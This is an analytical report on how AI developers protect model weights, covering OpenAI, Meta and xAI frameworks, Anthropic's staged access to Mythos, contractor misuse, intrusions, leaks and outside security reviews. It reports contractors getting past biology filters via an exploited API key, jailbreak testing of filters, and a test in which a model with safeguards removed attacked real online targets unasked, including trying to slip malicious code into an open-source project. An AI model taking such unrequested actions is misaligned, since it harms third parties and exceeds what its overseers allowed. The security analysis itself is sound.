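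Astra's hacking ability makes its weights worth stealing. In OpenAI's tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack on the computer running it. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

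OpenAI also measured how much its access rules limit what Astra will do. Under the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a trial attack to prove that a flaw was real. With Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives vetted defenders looser restrictions, it completed 92 percent. Both figures are for the same model, so much of the difference depends on who OpenAI believes the user is. Someone who stole the weights could avoid the access rules, although some of the trained refusals would remain until someone removed them.

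### OpenAI after a theft

To justify releasing a model rated High, OpenAI may argue that users can't access the dangerous ability, that monitoring will catch anyone who uses it, or that it can trust the people who have access to the model. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, the arguments about monitoring and trust would fail immediately. The argument that users can't access the ability would fail once the service's engineers had retrained the model.

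OpenAI's capability tests partly cover the case of a stolen model. The company tests versions of its models that hardly ever refuse, which reasonably approximate a stolen copy without refusals. But it matches the tests to the access it expects people to have, and it gives fine-tuning as an example of what to include if it plans to publish the weights. A thief could fine-tune a closed model too, so the tests may understate what a stolen model could do after further training.

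A theft would not clearly breach the framework's security requirements, because OpenAI hasn't said that its controls should stop a state. The company would have to review any safeguards that evidence showed weren't working. Under the companion framework, its response teams would investigate the cause and extent of an incident, try to contain it, fix the underlying weakness and report it to the authorities where the law required. These steps are useful, and Anthropic and Google set out less in their frameworks. But neither OpenAI document includes a plan for a stolen copy outside the company's control, and neither requires the company to hold back its next High model until it has found out how the thieves got in.

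A theft could give OpenAI grounds to relax its safeguards. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

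These conditions are stricter than Google's exception, which lets Google merely match other developers' security. They could still allow OpenAI to reduce its safeguards considerably, because it is easy to be more protective than a company with no safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clause covers weight security, but it may, since OpenAI counts security controls among its safeguards when it discusses Critical models.

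Suppose a government stole an OpenAI model and gave it to a domestic company, which then released an unfiltered product based on it. OpenAI could cite that release as a reason to loosen the rules for the original model if it could argue that the extra risk was small. Google could do the same after a public leak.

### Meta

Meta published the weights of its leading models for years but has since begun to keep some models closed, so its framework has to cover both. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the current version of the framework on 8 April, along with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark.

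Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases the security of the least risky models on how the company plans to release them, since theft hardly matters for a model that Meta is about to publish. The framework sets specific security requirements only for models that reach a high or critical threshold.

Meta rates a model's risk as high if releasing the model could contribute substantially to a type of catastrophe Meta has described, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with modest skills. It rates the risk as critical if continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially to such a catastrophe, even without a release. The risk is also critical if releasing the model would make such a catastrophe possible in a way nothing else could, and Meta can't reduce the risk.

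Meta usually tests a model before adding safeguards to decide which threshold applies, and that threshold determines the level of security. This order is right for protecting against theft because a thief can remove most safeguards. If a company based security on the risk of the finished product instead, it would underprotect a dangerous model whenever the model's filters were good.

For a model it rates high risk, Meta promises heightened access controls and security protections to prevent anyone from tampering with the weights or copying them out. For one it rates critical, it promises heightened access controls to prevent the same things, but only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The qualification applies only to the more dangerous models, the reverse of what one would expect.

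Meta is at least being honest when it says "technically feasible", given RAND's view that nobody could stop the most capable states. "Commercially practicable" is harder to defend, because it seems to allow Meta to leave out an effective protection if it costs too much or delays a product. The framework puts the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk in charge of the controls, but gives no test of what counts as practicable.

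The limits on development partly make up for this. Meta may continue to develop a critical model only if it has reduced the risk to moderate or lower. It acknowledges that the necessary security, including tight limits on who can access the weights, is incompatible with active development, because developers need to work with the model. If Meta followed this policy, a critical model would be stored where few people could access it, which is also a good way to protect it. But because a critical rating could halt development, Meta has a strong reason to rate a borderline model as only high risk.

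Meta has softened its wording on stopping development. In its earlier framework, quoted by METR, Meta said it would "stop development" and apply its listed measures if it could not mitigate a critical model. The matching sentence now includes only the measures, although the separate condition on development remains.

Other changes make the framework stricter. The earlier thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A substantial contribution is now usually enough, so more models should meet the thresholds. Meta has also added loss of control over AI to the risks it covers. It now promises a report with each major release, open or closed, that includes an overview of how it protects the weights. This may be the most useful change for closed models, because the framework itself gives little detail about their security.

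Meta doesn't link its security requirements to a class of attacker. It considers states and other groups, both skilled and unskilled, when assessing who might misuse a model, but for theft it refers only to threats from outside and inside the company. A security overview in a safety report could fill this gap, but the framework doesn't require the overview to include the names of the attackers or the controls' test results.

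Meta promises to release a model at the high threshold only after safeguards have reduced its risk to moderate. If a state stole such a model while it was closed, this promise would be the first to fail, because the state could return its copy to something close to the model Meta tested without safeguards. The state would then have the access that an open release would have given it, even though Meta had decided against one.

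Meta has a company-wide incident response programme, under which it reports critical incidents to others "as appropriate". It would also promptly update its published report on a model involved in a major incident. Its rules on governance and thresholds contain no steps specific to stolen weights. If a state stole a critical model, Meta could argue that keeping the state out had never been feasible or practicable, so the theft might not count as a failure to meet its standard.

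### xAI

In its 2025 framework, xAI, which makes the Grok models, set out to prevent motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical model information. That term seems broad enough to include training methods as well as weights. Protecting training methods would be ambitious, since knowledge of them leaks easily.

The standard does not cover ordinary or top-priority state operations. It presumably also excludes an employee recruited by a state, though it should cover one who steals a model for money or out of resentment. The standard corresponds roughly to RAND's OC3 class. "Motivated" is a loose description, however, because RAND separates its classes by staff, time and money, and a motivated attacker may have little of any of them.

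As written, xAI's standard is therefore close to Anthropic's ASL-3, which also does not cover the most skilled state attackers. But Anthropic has published a list of its main controls and recommends SL4 for some more capable models, so outsiders can see more of what its standard involves and where it falls short.

METR notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks to assess its models, unlike most of the other companies. A number is easier to check than a phrase such as "substantially contribute". But the benchmarks measure the models, not their security, so they can't show whether a thief could steal the weights. xAI also describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so they are less binding than the use of numbers makes them seem.

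xAI's security standard doesn't cover theft by states, so such a theft wouldn't violate it. The limits on malicious use would fail first, because they depend on xAI running the model. The 2025 framework lists steps that xAI might take in an emergency, such as alerting law enforcement, cutting off user accounts and shutting a system down. Of these, only alerting law enforcement could affect a copy on a foreign government's computers. METR found conditions for halting a release at xAI but none for halting development, so the company could keep training its next model on the breached network.

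## Restricted access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not sell the model to the public, because it thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to organisations that build or defend important software. This was a fairly pure case of staged access. It has since become a lasting arrangement in which a restricted model and a public one have the same weights.

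### From a leaked draft to Project Glasswing

The public first learned of Mythos by accident. Anthropic's website system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and nobody had done so for close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic closed off the files after Fortune told it about them on 26 March, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026). The company blamed human error and said the material did not involve its AI systems or core infrastructure. Days later, it also leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026).

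The leak came from a badly configured website, which is weak evidence about how well a company guards its models. It could still have helped a thief, because one of the files was a draft announcement of Mythos. Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026) quotes the draft, which said that Anthropic had finished training the model and that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Any intelligence service that read the news therefore knew, twelve days before the launch, that Anthropic had a model worth stealing.

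The draft also contained Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start, which the company carried out on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in software that many others depend on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

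Anthropic restricted access mainly because it expected other developers to have similar models soon. It wrote in the announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who does not work for Anthropic, wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him. Three days after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a model that might match Mythos at hacking, which suggested that the head start would be short.

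### One model behind two sets of rules

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The *System Card* (2026) for both products states that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", with additional safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology.

Fable's safeguards are mostly filters. When one flags a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It had deliberately made the filters too broad so it could release Fable sooner, and at first most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

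The filters seem to work well against ordinary customers. In Anthropic's hacking tests, they kept Fable from making any progress, although nobody was trying to evade them. Outsiders found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of paid attempts, though the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

Mythos 5 is the same model with some of the filters off. Anthropic lifts the hacking filters for security organisations. It also planned to offer selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry filters off and the hacking filters on. Anthropic can therefore offer at least three products from one set of weights, and it decides which one a customer gets by checking who they are.

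The arrangement also holds for later versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls that pair "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again says the two are the same underlying model. Neither statement uses the word "weights", but Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, attributes the differences in test scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The main change is that organisations now apply for access through one verification programme for security work or another for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* adds that flagged biology questions now usually go to a newer model, Opus 5, while hacking questions still go to Opus 4.8.

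| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone, behind filters |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, after a US government order |
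| Late June | Mythos 5 | About 100 American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Everyone again |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Everyone, behind filters |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that pass verification |

The suspension in June shows how much control a developer has over a model it hosts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the two models, and that the company disabled them for all customers. DW reports that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that access returned first to organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A foreign government that had already stolen the weights could have kept using them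 during the suspension, when the partners who were supposed to have a head start had no access.

### What one theft would yield

The public and restricted models have the same weights, so someone who steals the public model also has the restricted one, without the filters and customer checks that separate the two. The thief could take the weights from servers that answer ordinary customers, without finding out which ones handle the Glasswing partners' requests.

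The general release of Fable probably made the restricted model easier to steal, even though it gave ordinary customers little of the model's hacking ability. A model sold worldwide through Anthropic and several cloud companies needs many more machines than one offered to a few dozen organisations, and each group of machines that runs it needs a copy of the weights. The exposure of the weights was never very small, because Anthropic also offered Mythos Preview through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

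Anthropic could avoid this by selling a reduced model and keeping the full version on a few well-guarded machines. Maiwald and colleagues mention this approach for biology. Applying it to hacking would probably remove some of the programming ability that Fable's customers pay for.

A July test by the AI Security Institute gives some idea of what Mythos 5 can do without its usual safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the institute removed those safeguards and ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which it deliberately gave internet access. In ten runs a model acted against real targets online, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Nobody had asked for an attack on a real target, so a thief who wanted one could presumably get more out of the model.

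### The contractors' key

Some people outside the approved organisations used Mythos Preview. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and write examples for AI training, were using its models for things other than their assigned work. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

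SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported a similar case that month, in which a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day of the launch and used it regularly, though not for hacking. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did. The two cases may be the same incident, since both involve contractors and about two weeks of access, but the first account describes an exploited flaw and the second describes the use of a member's credentials. Anthropic said at the time that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

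Anthropic took 90 minutes to stop the unauthorised use once it knew about it, but it needed a tip from outside to find out, so the 90 minutes don't measure how fast it notices misuse. The late discovery did limited damage because the contractors had only a key to a model on Anthropic's machines, and their access ended when the key stopped working. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic would have learned of the loss from the same tip but had no way to get the model back.

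Hosting a model also lets a company find out afterwards what people did with it, because the company can keep the transcripts. Anthropic would have no transcripts from a stolen copy. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology filters were off for all traffic on the contractors' platforms, because a setting meant for internal use had disabled them and their logs. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it had another model search everything the contractors and staff had written. That model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Employees read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

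The episode also shows a weakness of restrictions that depend on settings, since one wrong setting removed a safeguard for eleven months. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed.

### Model 2

Anthropic can also withhold a model from all outsiders. In August it disclosed an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and scored about 1.5 points higher on the company's capability index. Anthropic had no plans to release it. Employees used the model heavily, according to SiliconANGLE, but the company considered it a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been. Mowshowitz suggests Anthropic might have kept the model internal because it was specialised for the company's own work, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors. Anthropic has since released two newer versions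 of Mythos, so Model 2 may no longer be more capable than the models customers can use.

Withholding a model protects well against misuse by customers, who can't jailbreak it without access. It also prevents competitors from distilling the model and avoids the risk that an employee of a vendor or partner shares a login.

Restricting access to a model doesn't stop someone from copying its weights. If employees use the model every day, the weights have to be on machines connected to the company's ordinary work, whether or not the model has customers. Withholding it may help a little by limiting the number of copies. But an unreleased model is also a more attractive target, because a thief gets abilities that nobody else can buy, and outsiders can't easily recognise the model's output.

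The theft of Model 2 would also do more harm than the theft of Mythos Preview in one respect, because no outside defender has used Model 2 to look for the flaws that a thief could find with it. Defenders got Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A company that keeps a model with much stronger hacking abilities to itself for months gives up the head start that staged access is supposed to give defenders.

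### How much time a theft would cost

Staged access is meant to give defenders time to repair software before attackers can use a comparable model without effective safeguards. Fable going on sale did not end that period, because the filters still kept most of the model's hacking ability from the public. In its summer estimate, the institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking. If that lag applies to Mythos Preview, which came out on 7 April, the defenders' head start lasted until some time between early August and early November.

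A thief who had the weights on launch day would have eliminated the defenders' entire head start. One who finished copying them on 22 May would have shortened it by two and a half to five and a half months. In either case, defenders would have lost that time only against the thief and anyone the thief shared the model with. A theft before 7 April would have been worse, because the thief could have started using the model before the defenders did.

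The number of flaws defenders have repaired by then matters more than the number of days, and 22 May is a useful date because Anthropic published its first results that day. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It said that progress was now limited by checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than by finding them.

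Some partners had used the time to look for flaws in their own software. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as a comparable search with an older Claude model had found in Firefox 148. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious.

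Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of 281 projects by 22 May, of which only 97 had a confirmed repair. That is 6 percent after six weeks. The share was higher for the most serious flaws, at 14 percent (75 of 530), according to an article reposted on longform.social. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design repairs. Someone who stole the model on 22 May could have used it to look for the serious flaws that had not yet been repaired.

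The Cloud Security Alliance also divides the 97 repairs by all 10,000 flaws and gets less than 1 percent. This understates the repair rate, because the 10,000 flaws include those that partners found in their own software, and Mozilla alone repaired more than 97.

Outsiders can check little of this. The security company VulnCheck searched the public register of software flaws and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly linked to Glasswing. A partner that repairs its own product has no need to mention the project, so the true number is probably much higher. The security specialist Bruce Schneier still objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the company's refusal to release details a big problem and notes that almost none of the flaws had been repaired. The good reasons for keeping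 an unrepaired flaw secret don't apply to totals by product or to flaws that everyone has already fixed.

Flaws also remain dangerous after developers write a fix, because attackers can work backwards from the fix to the flaw, as the Firefox study with GLM 5.3 showed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Many organisations take weeks to install updates, so someone who stole the model could attack them through flaws that already have a fix.

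### Staged access with imperfect security

Anthropic restricted Mythos while admitting that it could not keep the most skilled states from stealing it. The policy still made sense, because staged access keeps the model from fraud gangs and amateur hackers even if one intelligence service has a secret copy. Some evidence suggests that this works while the developer holds the weights. Anthropic (2026) reviewed cases of malicious use from December 2025 to August 2026 and found that the attackers had used its weaker models, not Fable or Mythos. However, the company can report only the misuse it detects, and Fable had been on sale for less than three months.

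A moderate risk of theft also leaves most of the expected head start that staged access gives defenders. Suppose, as an invented example, that the head start lasts 150 days and there is a 20 percent chance that someone steals the model during it, with every day equally likely. A theft would then shorten the head start by 75 days on average, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 75 = 15 days, a tenth of the total. Even if theft were certain, half of the head start would remain on average. Defenders would do best to repair the most dangerous flaws first, since they can't know when a thief might catch up.

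If theft is likely, a developer has more reason to give defenders early access. Keeping the model to itself is the other cautious option, but a thief could then use the model against software that nobody had repaired. Early access adds some risk because each new partner brings more accounts that someone might misuse. To address this, Anthropic made the 150 new organisations meet its security requirements, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners can query the model but don't receive its weights, so adding them should increase the risk of unauthorised use much more than the risk of theft.

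The programme does give attackers something else to steal, because Anthropic and its partners now have records of thousands of unrepaired flaws. An attacker with those records wouldn't have to search for the flaws, and wouldn't need the model at all to exploit those recorded with a working attack. The records are also tiny compared with the weights, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay theft of the weights for weeks would hardly slow theft of the records.

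## Intrusions, leaks and outside reviews of developers' security

Most public information about how well developers protect their weights comes from the developers themselves. But on 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that outside security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The rest of the public evidence consists of break-ins, leaks and a criminal trial. Nobody has publicly reported that an intruder copied the weights of a leading closed model, but this is weaker evidence of good security than it may seem.

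### The December 2026 reviews

Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic disputed the Financial Times' description of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to requests for comment.

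Anthropic's objection matters because outsiders can't see many of the controls at SL3. A reviewer without access can't test whether the software requires a second person's approval before anyone touches the weights, or whether an alarm goes off when someone starts to transfer a large file out. RAND could therefore have missed good protections, but it could just as easily have missed weaknesses, so the objection makes the ratings less certain without suggesting that they are too low. It also doesn't undermine the main finding about states, since Anthropic had conceded in August that it could not stop the most skilled states.

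A rating just below SL3 is also consistent with Anthropic's own description of its security. SL3 should stop insiders with real access to the weights, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. OpenAI has not said which attackers it expects to stop, so outsiders have less to compare its rating with.

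Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what it takes to stop a state such as China. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models.

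Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist staff with the companies. This is probably the more useful half of her advice, because the best state operations rarely become public and companies can hardly prepare for methods they don't know about.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), put more of the blame on the companies. She said their spending on security doesn't match what they say about the dangers of AI. She also said they "could do a lot more" and that the law should make them. Outsiders can't easily check her claim about spending without the companies' security budgets.

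*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, gave a similar outside estimate. It called the security of leading AI companies broadly equivalent to SL3 and inadequate against states. The difference between "broadly SL3" and "at or just below SL3" is too small to suggest that security changed between the two estimates. Their agreement gives the rating some support, but less than two independent inspections would, because both estimates may rest on the same published policies and well-known incidents.

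The reviews became public in a week when these companies had become more attractive targets for foreign spies. Faisal reports that on 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that American authorities do not consider the threat immediate or widespread. The discoveries could still matter a great deal to a government that has been storing other countries' encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Such a government might want a discovery more than the model that produced it. A mathematical method may fill only a few pages, so limits on outgoing data would not delay its theft.

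### Three researchers inside OpenAI

In September 2026 the public learned that three people had broken into OpenAI using Claude Opus 5, a model Anthropic sells to the public. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* identifies them as researchers in India from a firm called Hacktron. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they took over several OpenAI employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and used them to reach an internal code repository.

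Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the researchers were taking part in an OpenAI programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. They got in on 25 July and reported their findings to OpenAI. Сизов (2026) reports in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* that OpenAI paid them $6,500 and says it has fixed the problems. The reward was modest, since a dishonest finder could probably have sold a route into a leading AI company for much more.

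Nobody has reported that the team reached any model weights. A developer can keep weights on separate systems with stricter controls, so an intruder who can read some of the company's code may still be far from reaching them. The code can still be valuable, because it may contain training methods, which RAND treats as a target in their own right, and may help an intruder work out where the weights are and who can access them.

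The Hacktron researchers stopped and reported the flaws, as participants in such programmes are supposed to do. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) describes the code repository as the point they had reached by then. An intelligence service in the same position would have kept quiet and looked for the next weakness. Because the researchers stopped, their failure to reach the weights is not evidence that the weights were safe, and it is hard to say how much further a hostile team could have gone.

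The operation's low cost is more significant. Hacktron's team of three falls between RAND's OC2 and OC3 classes of attacker, both of which SL3 is supposed to stop. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that anyone could break into a company like OpenAI with tools that cost $200 a month. "Anyone" is an exaggeration, since the three researchers find flaws for a living, but a commercially available model did help them get inside a company that spends heavily on computing and employs many security staff. A better model will presumably be available for the same price next year.

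### The leak of LLaMA

The best-known leak of model weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and sent the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on the internet forum 4chan, and copies spread immediately. Weights from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way in early 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had posted them.

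Both companies had given the files to other people, so the files were only as secure as the least careful recipient kept them. This supports Anthropic's approach in Project Glasswing, whose partners could send questions to Mythos Preview but never received its weights. The two leaks are poor evidence of how hard it is to steal weights from a developer's own servers, but they do show how little time a developer has once a copy leaks. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but anyone who had already downloaded LLaMA could keep using and sharing it.

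### The OpenAI intrusion of 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports, citing two people familiar with the incident, that the hacker took details from those discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. The stolen details were therefore algorithmic insights, or at least hints about them.

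OpenAI's executives told the staff about the theft in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security, and they did not inform the FBI. The public found out in July 2024.

The hacker may have been a private individual, as the executives believed, but intelligence services often work through people who appear to be private individuals, and the FBI is better placed than an AI company to tell the difference. The executives also decided whether to go public based on whether customer data had been stolen. By that test, a company could keep quiet about the theft of its best model's weights, the loss most relevant to AI safety.

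### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The clearest public case of insider theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account, more than a thousand according to American prosecutors. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training models. While still employed by Google, Ding was building an AI company in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

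The files contained technical knowledge instead of weights, and a control designed to detect a terabyte leaving the network would have missed them. Google found most of the uploads only around the end of 2023, when it reviewed his network activity. By then the earliest were about a year and a half old. Google is one of the best-equipped companies in the world at computer security, which suggests that detecting an employee who copies documents slowly is difficult for anyone.

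The verdict also complicates the distinction developers draw between insiders who act for a state and those who don't. xAI aims to stop non-state attackers, and Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover insiders compromised by a state. Ding wanted to get rich with his own company, but to convict him of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended his thefts to benefit the Chinese government or bodies it controls, or knew that they would. An employee like Ding fits both categories, and a company deciding whom to watch cannot tell in advance which one applies.

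### Spying on staff and offices

Developers have begun to treat their own buildings and recruitment as targets. A bug in an OpenAI meeting room is among the cases that have alarmed Silicon Valley, according to a Financial Times report of November 2026 summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they join.

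These are old methods. RAND's experts thought that placing a job candidate would usually succeed if a state made the operation a top priority. A hidden microphone can't be used to steal a model's weights, but it is well suited to picking up algorithmic insights.

OpenAI has hired from the CIA, made a former FBI official its head of corporate security and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence services for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta's laboratory for its most advanced models has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

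Such measures address insider threats, where the developers' published standards are weakest. They also cost much less than the special hardware and isolated networks of RAND's higher levels. They will work best against visitors, curious colleagues and applicants with weak cover stories. If a state recruits an engineer whose job requires access to the weights, that engineer is already authorized to enter the building, and the developer then depends on two-person approval and monitoring.

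### Why the silence about stolen weights is weak evidence

No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known, although these models have been valuable since at least 2023. Developers' defences may have worked so far, or thefts may have gone undetected or undisclosed.

Theft of model weights is hard to notice because the thief takes a copy and the original stays in place. Anthropic learned only from an outside tip that contractors were using Mythos Preview without permission, even though every request went through its own machines. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls that incident perhaps the most significant of several recent lapses at Anthropic. A spy running a stolen copy on a private server would leave even less evidence. Incidents that are discovered may also stay secret. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the 2023 intrusion for over a year, and a government that discovers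 a theft by a rival may prefer to monitor the thieves in secret.

How much the silence tells depends on the kind of theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone considered it 20 percent likely in advance that a state would have secretly stolen a leading model by now, and thought that such a theft would have a 20 percent chance of becoming public. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate only slightly:

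P(theft | silence) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.17

A public leak would be easier to detect, because thousands of people would download the file and talk about it. If such a leak had a 98 percent chance of becoming known, the absence of any report would, by the same calculation, lower an initial estimate of 20 percent to about half a percent. So it is fairly safe to believe that no leading closed model is circulating freely, but whether an intelligence service has one is almost as uncertain as if nobody had looked.

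The gap between Chinese open-weight models and the best closed models is some evidence against widespread sharing of stolen models, but very little against a secret copy. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and that they trail the best closed models by some months. If Chinese companies had the newest American weights, the gap might be smaller. But a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it from companies that publish their work, and a company that did receive it could not release the copy without revealing the theft.

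### What distillation copies

Developers have much more public evidence of distillation than of weight theft, because distillation happens through their own customer accounts. In an early demonstration in March 2023, researchers at Stanford University had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions much as OpenAI's model did. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100.

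Training on another model's answers works because each answer contains a little information about how that model would continue a text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When completing a diagnosis, it might give "flu" 60 percent, "cold" 30 percent and "pneumonia" 10 percent. In the textbook form of distillation, the new model learns to match all of these probabilities. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the chosen word, such as "flu", and would have to ask many times to learn that pneumonia was a possibility. Distillation through a customer account therefore takes many questions, and the new model learns most about the subjects they cover.

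The new model also needs considerable ability to begin with. Alpaca would not have worked without LLaMA, which Meta had already trained at great expense. A company that distils a leading model still has to collect data, train its own base model and run experiments. Distillation saves it some of the later work, such as writing good examples of reasoning, programming and tool use.

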